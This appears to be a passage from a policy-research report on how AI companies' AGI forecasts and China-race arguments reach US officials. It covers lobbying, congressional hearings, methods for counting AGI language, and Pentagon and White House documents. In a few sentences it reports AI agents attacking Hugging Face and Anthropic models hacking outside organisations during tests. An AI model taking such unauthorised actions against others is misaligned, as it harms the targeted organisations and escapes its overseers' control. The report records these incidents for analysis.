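| OpenAI, October 2025 | China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, and the United States 51 | More American electricity generation |

The Google quotation comes from Abiri, and most of Amazon's requests from Dinesh, in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University. Amazon made its point about leadership in its statement welcoming the Action Plan. The last row comes from a later submission, in which OpenAI (2025) again gave 2030 as China's target. An official can check the submission's electricity figures without forming an opinion of OpenAI.

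When the White House published the plan in July 2025, it contained much of what the companies wanted. Dinesh closely matches some provisions to company proposals, such as Meta's for a nationwide water permit for data centres. A match doesn't prove influence, because in January, before any company wrote in, President Trump had promised to deregulate AI. Dinesh answers that agencies must consider public comments, but that duty applies to binding regulations, which the plan is not. Dinesh also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, which anyone can download, arguing that no other leading company discussed them. But OpenAI also discussed them, saying that the country needed both open and closed models.

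The plan did not give companies everything they wanted. Dinesh notes that it called for stronger enforcement of chip controls, although Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted looser rules. This is only partly right about OpenAI, which wanted strict controls on China and lighter ones on democracies, as PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* explains. The plan also did not address copyright. But Trump took OpenAI's side when he unveiled it, saying that AI developers could not pay for every book and article and that "China's not doing it" (Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*). The remark shows that the argument had reached the president, but not who had brought it to him.

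### Altman in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of advanced AI and suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. On 8 May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. According to Abiri, he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senators had framed that hearing as a race. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said she wanted to win too.

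Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that suggested the American lead was smaller than many thought. The politics had also changed, since the new president disliked AI regulation and state legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills.

Another clue is that in 2023 Altman was more welcoming to regulation that was further off. Nine days after the first hearing, Reuters reported his warning that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's rules. European legislators were then close to passing a binding law, while Congress was nowhere near creating a licensing agency.

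State laws became the main subject of dispute in the United States. Two weeks after the 2025 hearing, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, persuaded by supporters' warnings that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate was not persuaded to override the states and removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The White House, which accepted the warning about China, then proposed in the Action Plan to steer federal funds away from states with burdensome AI rules. Dinesh calls this preemption in effect, but a state that gives up the money can keep its law, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that true preemption needs an act of Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

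The companies have spent heavily on politics. From 2020 to mid-2025, by Dinesh's count, Meta spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $84.5 million, Google $58.2 million and Microsoft $44.2 million, while OpenAI spent $2.6 million, Nvidia $2.2 million and Anthropic $1.4 million. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, and most of the bills the largest companies lobbied on had nothing to do with AI. Election spending has focused more on AI. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

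### Companies that gain from a smaller threat

Nvidia has the opposite interest from a laboratory that wants protection from Chinese competitors. The less Washington fears Chinese AI, the more chips Nvidia can sell in China. Abiri cites the company's estimate that new export restrictions would cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN that Americans need not worry about China's military using American chips, because it could not rely on them. Four months later he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about regulation in the West. Both statements could be true, but Nvidia stood to gain from each, because the first supports selling chips to China and the second supports fewer rules for Nvidia's customers at home.

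Anthropic uses the threat to ask for tighter controls on those same chips. Axios (2025) reported in March that Amodei and Clark were about to press the case with the House committee on China and others. In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) asked the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips worldwide. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* repeated the request for strict controls, as did Amodei in September 2026. The company has been consistent, but it has had little to lose by taking this position, because it does not sell chips and the controls hold back Chinese companies that compete with it.

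Laboratories also supply evidence about their competitors. After a House hearing in June 2025, Clark (2025) answered a written question about how urgent a threat models like DeepSeek's R1 posed, and cited Anthropic's own analysis of R1. Anthropic sells a competing model, Claude, so it stood to gain if R1 looked dangerous.

These conflicting interests are useful to officials, who can ask Nvidia to find fault with Anthropic's evidence and Anthropic to find fault with Nvidia's.

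### The argument of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri, a law professor, calls the use of China as an argument against safety rules the "Regulation Sacrifice". He means the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would make the winner safer. The belief makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow companies enough to matter, and if coming first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and concludes that each country's rush to win leaves every country more vulnerable.

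His best evidence is about whether a lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

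These numbers are evidence against promises of a long lead in chatbots, but they are weaker evidence about AGI. Scores converge when models approach the top of a test, and users' votes for the better answer don't measure a model's ability to break into a military network. A gap of a few months could also grow if AI came to do most AI research, as happens in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Abiri is less convincing on regulatory delay. He reports that China's mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months. This disproves the common claim that Beijing lets its companies do as they please. But it also shows that a safety rule can delay a company by half a year in a contest where, by Abiri's own account, leads last only months. He gives examples of rules that speed companies up, such as a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision, which cut approval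 times by 40%. Most of these examples, though, come from finance, cars and medicines, and companies that complete a voluntary scheme may have been stronger from the start.

He also makes the industry look more united than it is. He quotes Anthropic as asking the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but leaves out the next words, "at the federal agencies". The passage is about agencies adopting AI faster, not safety rules for developers, and elsewhere in the same submission Anthropic asked for more government testing.

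Abiri says that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves powerful interests. This may explain why companies repeat it, but his three objections don't depend on whether executives are sincere. They don't depend on Abiri's own motives either. He teaches at Peking University, and a suspicious American official might note that China would benefit if Washington stopped racing. But his benchmark figures come from Stanford University's *AI Index*, and where he works doesn't affect their accuracy.

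### The "deep hype" analysis

Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and treats AGI itself as a product of hype. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can check that promise now, so investors can keep believing it, whereas ordinary hype is about a product that soon succeeds or disappoints. He finds nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, including what AGI means, when it will arrive and how it would affect the balance of power. He argues that venture capitalists profit from this vagueness because they make money by betting on technologies that do not exist yet.

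He shows how much the meaning of AGI can vary. According to press reports he cites, Microsoft and OpenAI privately defined it as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profit. In public, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. He also observes that developers can present AGI as close enough to justify investment and light regulation now, yet distant enough that they never have to answer for a missed date.

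The paper has serious weaknesses as a guide to whether a warning is true. It is a theoretical essay based on selected statements by prominent people, and it barely covers geopolitics. Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges that experts dispute whether AGI is feasible, but later calls it a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", which assumes the answer. He also dates the Future of Life Institute's pause letter to six days after Altman's 2023 testimony, but it came out nearly two months before the testimony.

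A deeper problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves counts both promises and warnings as hype. If a company's optimism is discounted because it attracts investors, and its warnings because they make it look responsible, nothing it could say would count as evidence of sincerity. Some forecasters also do give specific dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. Anthropic's prediction for late 2026 or 2027 came with a list of abilities that outsiders can test. Belsunces Gonçalves's criticism is strongest against speakers who give neither a date nor a definition.

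### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

A motive to say something makes the statement less informative, but doesn't make it false. Nvidia would profit if export controls really were useless, and Anthropic would profit if they really were vital.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company privately expects AGI by 2028. A company that expects it would have a 95% chance of saying so publicly, and one that doesn't would still have an 80% chance of saying so, because the claim attracts investors. After hearing the claim, the official should raise the estimate only slightly, to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 34%.

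Now suppose the company does something expensive, such as delaying a profitable product because it fears what the product could do. If companies that believe the warning would do this half the time and others a tenth of the time, the estimate rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or about 68%. A costly action is persuasive to the extent that a company that did not believe the warning would avoid taking it. Asking for a rule that mainly burdens competitors does not meet this standard. Anthropic's suggestion that government might compel developers to run safety tests comes closer because Anthropic would have to run them too, though a company that already tests its models would pay less to comply than one that does not.

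A statement is also more credible when it works against the speaker's interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both used R1 to argue for action on China. Yet OpenAI conceded that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models", and Anthropic conceded that R1 showed no capabilities directly relevant to national security. Officials have more reason to trust these concessions than the warnings that accompanied them.

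Emails that emerge in lawsuits, contracts with investors and the testimony of former staff offer another check, because they can show whether executives use the same timeline when no official is listening. This evidence needs care, since companies also exaggerate to investors. Zuckerberg's notes revealed that Facebook had prepared its argument about China for use against a break-up, although they did not contradict what he said in public.

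The last check is consistency over time, which involves comparing when a speaker's view changed with the dates of new evidence and pending decisions. Amodei told Congress in July 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries, said in January 2026 that slowing down was impossible, and called for a slower pace that September. His view of China stayed the same, but his view of the pace changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That timing is consistent with a response to evidence, but also with self-interest, since a shared limit on the pace of development would hurt his leading company less than competitors trying to catch up.

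OpenAI changed its position in the same month. On 9 September 2026 Reuters reported that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules, whereas in March 2025 it had wanted a purely voluntary partnership. Binding rules would restrict OpenAI, which makes the call more credible than a speech about danger. But if Congress wrote a national law to replace stricter state laws, it could also give the company what it had sought since 2025. To judge how much OpenAI was offering to give up, officials would need to see whether it supported a federal law that left those state laws in force.

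## Counting AGI language in hearings and strategy documents

If warnings about AGI have reached security policymakers, AGI language should appear in what they say and sign. Counting it takes little effort, and an analyst who writes down the rules can repeat the count every few months. But a careless count can easily be wrong by half, and even a careful one measures only the words policymakers use.

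### Texts, terms and denominators

Hearing transcripts record what members of Congress and their witnesses say aloud. Witnesses also submit written statements, and the Congressional Record covers floor speeches. Many people review the other relevant texts before anyone signs them: the national security and defence strategies, President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessments and the yearly defence authorisation acts. A mention in one of these means more than a mention in a speech, because lawyers and rival agencies could have removed it. Speeches and official documents therefore need separate counts. If members talked about AGI more every year but the threat assessments never mentioned it, a combined total would hide the difference.

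The core search terms are "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A second list should include phrases that people use for the same idea, such as "powerful AI", "transformative AI", "human-level AI" and "automated AI research". The second list should have its own total, because someone who says "powerful AI" may only mean a good chatbot.

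Raw totals rise whenever Congress holds more hearings, so the count needs a denominator. A rate per 10,000 words shows how much of the discussion is about AGI, but one enthusiastic member can double it. The share of AI hearings in which at least one member used a term is steadier and is a better measure of how widely the language has spread.

That share depends on a good list of AI hearings, which is hard to find. An online tracker called *Hearings* collects meetings with AI in the title or in the committee's name. Of the 40 entries it showed in spring 2026, seven seem to qualify only through a subcommittee's name. These include hearings on packing the Supreme Court and on the American stone slab industry, which are listed because the House subcommittee responsible for courts and intellectual property also has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. Four more entries are Senate business meetings,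 where committees vote on bills. If ten hearings on the list mentioned AGI, they would make up 25% of all 40 entries, but 34% of the 29 left after removing those eleven. The tracker carries a warning that its coverage is partial, and it omits the most useful hearing for this purpose, held by the House China committee on 25 June 2025.

Politics also affects the schedule, because the majority party decides which hearings take place. In 2026 the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a letter asking the Republican Speaker for hearings on AI after Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations during tests. Members in the minority may worry about AGI for months before they get a hearing at which to say so, though they can raise their concerns earlier in letters and floor speeches.

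### Errors in the search

In Congress, "AGI" often means adjusted gross income, the figure that determines which tax deductions and credits an American can claim. Counts of the term can therefore rise in a year with a big tax bill, even if interest in AI hasn't grown. Requiring a phrase such as "artificial intelligence" or "AI model" within 50 words of "AGI" removes most of the tax references. Reading 100 of the passages the filter keeps and 100 that it rejects shows how often it is wrong.

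Formatting and errors in the transcripts can distort the counts. The transcript of the June 2025 hearing, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), has a number at the end of every line. Members said "artificial general intelligence" twice, but both times a line break and a number split the phrase, so a search of the raw text for the exact phrase finds nothing. One witness discussed what to do if uncontrollable AI systems "appear eminent". He evidently said "imminent", but a search for that word would miss the remark. The transcript also attributes one witness's answer to the congressman who had asked the question, so a count that separates members from witnesses would assign those words to the wrong group.

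Official transcripts often appear months after the hearing, so counts for the most recent months will be too low. An analyst should either leave those months out or work from the video. Witnesses also answer some questions only in writing. In June 2025, for example, Representative Jill Tokuda ran out of time while asking about AGI and requested written replies.

Witnesses inflate counts of AGI language in hearings more than any other source. Committees invite them for their views, so a chairman who wants a hearing about superintelligence can choose a witness who will talk about it. Counting members' and witnesses' statements separately removes part of this effect.

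### Recording what a speaker means

A count of the term "AGI" does not distinguish a senator who believes a company's forecast from one who reads it out to mock it. For each passage, coders should therefore record whether the speaker endorses the claim, doubts it or merely quotes it. They should also record which claim it is, because the beliefs that AGI is near, that it would give one country a decisive advantage and that it could escape control lead to different policies.

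Two people should code the same sample separately, following written rules. Suppose they read 100 passages and decide whether each endorses the claim that AGI is near. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 45. The first coder alone says yes to 7, and the second alone to 8. They agree on 85 passages, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. The first coder says yes 47% of the time and the second 48%, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.47 × 0.48 + 0.53 × 0.52, or about 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over luck they achieved:

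(0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers would accept 0.70, but the coders should still discuss the 15 passages on which they differed and make the coding rules more precise.

Kappa matters most when the thing counted is rare, as endorsements of imminent AGI are likely to be. Suppose instead that both coders say yes to 2 passages, both say no to 90, and they disagree on the other 8, with each coder saying yes to 4 of them. They now agree 92% of the time, which sounds better, but mostly because both said no to passages that were obviously irrelevant. Each coder says yes to only 6 passages, so chance alone would produce 89% agreement, and kappa is about 0.29.

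### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

The China committee's hearing lasted 100 minutes. Sixteen members attended and fourteen spoke. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, said lawmakers had shown a level of awareness "unthinkable just months ago". The transcript runs to roughly 15,000 words. "AGI" appears 11 times, "ASI" and "superintelligence" 5 times each, and "artificial general intelligence" twice, for a total of 23. Speakers often gave a term and its abbreviation together, and counting each pair once leaves 19 mentions. Depending on the counting method, the rate per 10,000 words is about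 7 ("AGI" alone), 13 (each pair counted once) or 15 (every term counted).

| Speaker | Separate mentions | What the speaker did with the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | 5 | Defined AGI with help from *The Matrix*, said China was trying to dominate it, promoted his AGI Safety Act |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | 5 | Asked whether China, Russia or the United States could lose control of it |
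| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | 2 | Said the first country to reach ASI would probably be the century's superpower |
| Neal Dunn (Republican) | 1 | Asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world" |
| Ten other members | 0 | |
| Mark Beall (witness) | 6 | Warned about loss of control, asked for classified testing and a narrow dialogue with China |
| Jack Clark (witness) | 0 | Predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 |
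| Thomas Mahnken (witness) | 0 | Stressed how uncertain the competition was |

Clark made the most specific claim of imminence at the hearing, but a search for "AGI" finds no mentions by him. He repeated his date to two members and told a third that he could hardly emphasise enough how short the timeline was. None of the members' 13 mentions included a date. Torres stated clearly that superintelligence would be decisive and called for "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", but he did not say when he expected superintelligence to arrive. Beall told one member that superintelligence "could come about in the next several years". He was more guarded in his opening statement, where he said that nobody knew the timelines and reported a "San Francisco consensus" that such systems may arrive sooner than anyone is prepared for. A coder would have to mark his answer to the member as his own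 claim and the consensus as a quotation.

Transformer cited seven members as evidence of the new awareness, but four of them never used any of the terms. One of the four, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, still belongs on the list because he said that AI systems would soon conduct their own research and development, which is the core of the argument for rapid progress beyond AGI. Ro Khanna's question about outside testing of high-risk applications would make sense even if AGI were decades away. Transformer left out Torres, who had made the boldest claim about what superintelligence would do for its owner. Counting members who expressed the idea as well as those who used the words gives five out of fourteen.

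Moran also came closest to raising preventive action. He asked what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall placed it at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors, but he described this as the point where the danger starts and recommended that the government test such systems. Neither man said what should happen if China got there. Mahnken, answering someone else, warned that data centres would become targets. These exchanges carry almost no weight in a word count, although they bear more directly on the use of force than Krishnamoorthi's remarks about *The Matrix*.

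### How claims pass from witnesses to members

Tokuda began her question by telling Beall what his testimony had made clear about superintelligence. Her five mentions were partly a response to his, so excluding witnesses' words from the count does not remove the effect of inviting him. She might have raised the subject anyway, but one hearing is not enough to tell.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of transfer in six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and then among senators: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values against China's.

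Leach also found that senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". If forecasts of AGI lose their caveats in the same way, an official could be more certain of a forecast than the person who made it.

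The evidence for this is thin. Leach presents chosen examples rather than frequencies, so readers cannot tell how often senators dropped or kept a qualification. Nothing shows that Blumenthal had Altman's remark in mind. Leach is the only coder the paper describes and set out to find framings that serve the industry, so a second, less committed coder would be especially useful. The method does catch references to AGI that a search for the term would miss. Blumenthal spoke of being perhaps "a couple of years away" from "superhuman AI". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the value of success at $14 quadrillion or more, and Leach had to add in brackets that he meant success in building AGI.

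### How many members take AGI seriously

*What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, tried to cover every member of Congress. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score them. One score measured how seriously the member took AGI, and another measured how much the member worried about a danger to humanity as a whole. A third ran from 0, for members who did not connect AI with China, to 100, for those whose only motive was competition with China. The searches and scoring cost about $300.

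The post concludes that roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously and names 21, ten of them Republicans. The scores showed no obvious split by ideology. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members. If the study covered all 535 voting seats, the 21 are about 4% of Congress, or 5% to 6% of the members whose statements Claude could score.

Concern about China was far more common. Most members who discussed AI were thinking about relations with China, and the most conservative were the most likely to care only about that. Even among the 21, the author described seven as worried only or mostly about losing a race. Dean Ball's account of the White House suggests a similar pattern there.

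The June hearing provides a small check on the list, which includes Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran but not Torres or Dunn. Dunn used the term only once, in passing, which is a weak reason to include him. Torres's omission is harder to explain, because he had said at a public hearing that whoever reached superintelligence first would set the rules for the world. Either Claude did not find the statement or GPT-4o gave it little weight. The true number may well be higher than 21, but one omission is not enough to estimate how much higher.

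The author checked the quotes in the post, found only a minor mistake in the wider data, and spot-checked the scores, but acknowledged that they were noisy. A better test would have two people code 50 members without seeing the model's scores and then compare all three sets of scores. Anyone repeating the study should also keep the same models and instructions, or rescore the old statements with the new ones, because a change of model could otherwise be mistaken for a change in Congress.

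The results are also out of date. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting AI bills in September 2026, after a departing Anthropic researcher's warning went viral. Ted Cruz, who had framed the May 2025 Senate hearing as a race, was calling the subject "scary stuff". A count from September would be much higher than one from January, but it would reflect the researcher's warning and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as well as forecasts. An analyst should therefore mark such events on the chart before attributing the rise to company executives.

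None of these numbers measures what officials believe. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a reader who works in policy warned that some politicians who explain an issue best are also the most captured by special interests, and that a member can profess concern and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Conversely, an official who has read the classified assessments and takes AGI very seriously may have good reason never to mention it in public. Votes, budget requests and private testimony are better evidence of belief, although officials can have other motives for each.

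### Which official documents use the terms

Some official documents fall between accepting the claim of imminent AGI and ignoring it. The Action Plan of July 2025 never mentions AGI. In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, whose duties include studying technologies that could lead to AGI. Biden's 2024 memorandum sets rules for "frontier AI models", so searching it only for "AGI" will miss most of the relevant content. Each edition of the threat assessments and the national security and defence strategies also needs to be searched with both lists of terms.

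A rate per 10,000 words is nearly useless for the defence act. The act is so long that the rate for a handful of mentions rounds to zero, even though those mentions create a legal duty. Recording where a term occurs works better for documents like this. A mention in a binding instruction matters more than one in a finding, which matters more than one in the introduction.

The mentions are also weak evidence of influence. To show that a forecast of AGI changed the Action Plan or the defence act, a researcher would need drafts, minutes or an account from someone present at the discussions.

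In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dating from 2023 to 2025, to study securitisation, which means winning acceptance that an issue is an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. They mapped which words occur close together rather than counting words. Two terms were linked if they appeared together in a moving 15-word window more often than their frequency would predict. A term with many links is central to how a government writes about AI.

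In the American texts, the most connected term was "risk", which was linked to 39% of the other terms in the network, followed by "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system". In the Chinese texts, it was *anquan*, which means both safety and security and was most closely linked to "stability". No term for AGI or superintelligence was among the five most connected in the American, Chinese or European network. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their view, Washington treats AI as a system to make reliable, Brussels as a product to certify and Beijing as part of the social order.

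The choice of texts matters more than the mathematics for judging fear of AGI. The American terms with the most influence in the network were education, employment, finance, justice and health. These belong to domestic regulation, and defence documents would probably produce different terms. Some of the links are also very weak. Guo and Zhang base their account of American "safety" largely on its closeness to "robustness" and "reliability", but they report that each of those two words appears in only 15 windows. If the program moves forward one word at a time, a word that occurs once will appear in exactly 15 windows, so the finding may depend on a single occurrence of each word.

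### After the renaming

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial" with "super", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported this alongside a bill, presented the next day, to ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could disempower humanity. Trump had applied the term to all AI systems, not only the kind the bill would ban.

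This makes any time series of "superintelligence" mentions in executive documents unusable. If a strategy mentioned "artificial intelligence" 200 times and "superintelligence" twice, and the next edition only replaced the first term with the second, mentions of "superintelligence" would rise from 2 to 202 with no change in anyone's thinking. Names such as the "Super Intelligence Force" would add more. Spelling can't separate the two senses, because the transcriber decides where to put the space. Common Dreams quotes Trump's speech with the word written both ways. The new abbreviation, "SI", is also ambiguous because it is already a classification marking for signals intelligence.

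Congress has mostly kept using the term "AI". EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push*, published on 3 December 2026, cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found "super intelligence" in one in 12 sampled social media posts by Republican politicians. This is the newest count of any of these terms, but it covers only one party and does not include hearings. Trump's order binds executive agencies where the law permits, but not members of Congress.

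An analyst can continue a congressional series on "superintelligence" by reading each occurrence and coding its meaning. For executive documents, it is safer to end the "superintelligence" series in September 2026 and rely on "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence", which the order does not affect. Use of these terms may also shift if officials who once wrote "AGI" adopt the president's phrase.

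## Judging whether officials feel more urgency

Speeches are weak evidence that officials feel a decision cannot wait, because a senator can warn about superintelligence in a hearing and lose nothing if it never arrives. As with companies' warnings, actions that involve sacrifice or risk, such as spending money, dropping other plans or angering a powerful company, are more persuasive.

### What different acts cost

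In a 1997 article on signalling in foreign policy, James Fearon distinguished two ways in which an act can be costly. A government can sink costs, as it does when it pays for a new laboratory. Or it can tie its hands by making it painful to back down later, as it does when it promises a public report by a fixed date. The signs of urgency below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

- speeches and interviews
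- new offices and task forces, which take up senior officials' time, though a president can announce one in a social media post
- reporting duties, which leave a visible gap if nobody writes the report, though Congress usually gives the work to someone else
- budgets, which take money from other programmes
- orders that upset powerful interests, such as a ban on chip sales worth billions

How much officials give up for a policy shows how serious they are, but not why they acted. A government might subsidise data centres because it expects AGI or because it wants economic growth. To attribute a decision to an AGI claim, an analyst needs evidence linking the two. The official may have cited the claim or heard it shortly before drafting the policy, or the policy may include a measure that would make little sense if AGI were impossible or very distant.

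### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission wanted leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to receive multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges contractors to fill those orders first.

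Aschenbrenner had predicted a similar government project five months earlier. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report of nearly 800 pages offered hardly any evidence of this. His objection is serious. China was plainly investing in AI, but a country can do that without a national project to build AGI first.

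The commission gave up very little by making the recommendation, since it only advises Congress and had no programme of its own to cut. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken says that people in Congress deal with the "alligators closest to the boat", while the commission looks at the horizon or beyond it. The commission may therefore recommend preparing for things its members consider distant, although a call to race suggests more urgency than that.

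In December 2025 Congress created a committee to study AGI, not a programme to build it. The month before, President Trump had compared the urgency of his Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research.

By 2026 the commission's most prominent advice was about chips, data and models that already existed, even though AI had become far more capable over the previous two years. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights", but none with AGI in its title. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations. On AI, the commission wanted independent security checks before Chinese open-weight models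 (models that anyone can download and run) are used for sensitive work, and it wanted exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that America needs. The summary may be incomplete, but it would probably have mentioned a second call for a Manhattan Project.

### Buchanan and Vance

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's term. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit these systems. He also considered staying ahead in AI fundamental to US national security. The interview is good evidence of what one senior official believed, but because he gave it after leaving office, it is weaker evidence of why the Biden administration acted.

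The Biden administration's main restrictions on chip sales to China date from October 2022, before ChatGPT and most of the public claims about imminent AGI. Those claims are more likely to have influenced the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which limited chip exports worldwide. The administration issued it in its last days, over Nvidia's loud objections. Officials who expected very powerful AI within a few years would have had reason to hurry. But they would also have hurried because they were about to leave office, and their published reasons were about military, cyber and weapons risks. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

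Vice President JD Vance told another *New York Times* columnist, Ross Douthat, that same month that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of imminent AGI, and that he worried about this kind of thing. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the administration published an Action Plan that did not mention AGI.

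### The Pentagon's steering committee

Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 has the clearest documentary record. In March 2025, Mitre described AGI's five security problems to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, chaired by Senator Mike Rounds. Four months later, Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The provision became law that December, with the committee renamed more vaguely as the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

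The committee's name no longer includes AGI, but the law's text still does, as reproduced in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) on AGORA, a database of AI laws. Four of the committee's six duties mention AGI: to write a policy for systems that approach or achieve it, analyse which technologies could lead to it, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop defences against their using it. The other two are to study how general-purpose AI would affect commanders and to plan its adoption, including ways for people to override it.

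These duties suggest that legislators thought AGI was possible, but they do not show that Congress expected it soon, since the committee is to consider "multiple time horizons". The act does not define AGI, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a definition from IBM to explain the provision.

Advocates also wanted the committee. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists it among the group's successes. That doesn't establish who persuaded Rounds, but it means the claim could have entered the law by at least two routes that don't require an AI executive, expert testimony and organised advocacy.

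Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the provision came with no dedicated staff or budget. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are supposed to lead the committee, but its members can delegate the work to subordinates. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The report must include an unclassified part for the public. The law ends the committee's mandate in December 2027.

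The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it had done so, though the department was not required to announce the committee. They warn that such committees sometimes exist mainly to signal concern to Congress.

The Pentagon's general push for AI was more forceful. In a January strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules to allow quick adoption of the most advanced models. Both documents show urgency, but officials who only wanted better software than China's would also have reason to issue these instructions.

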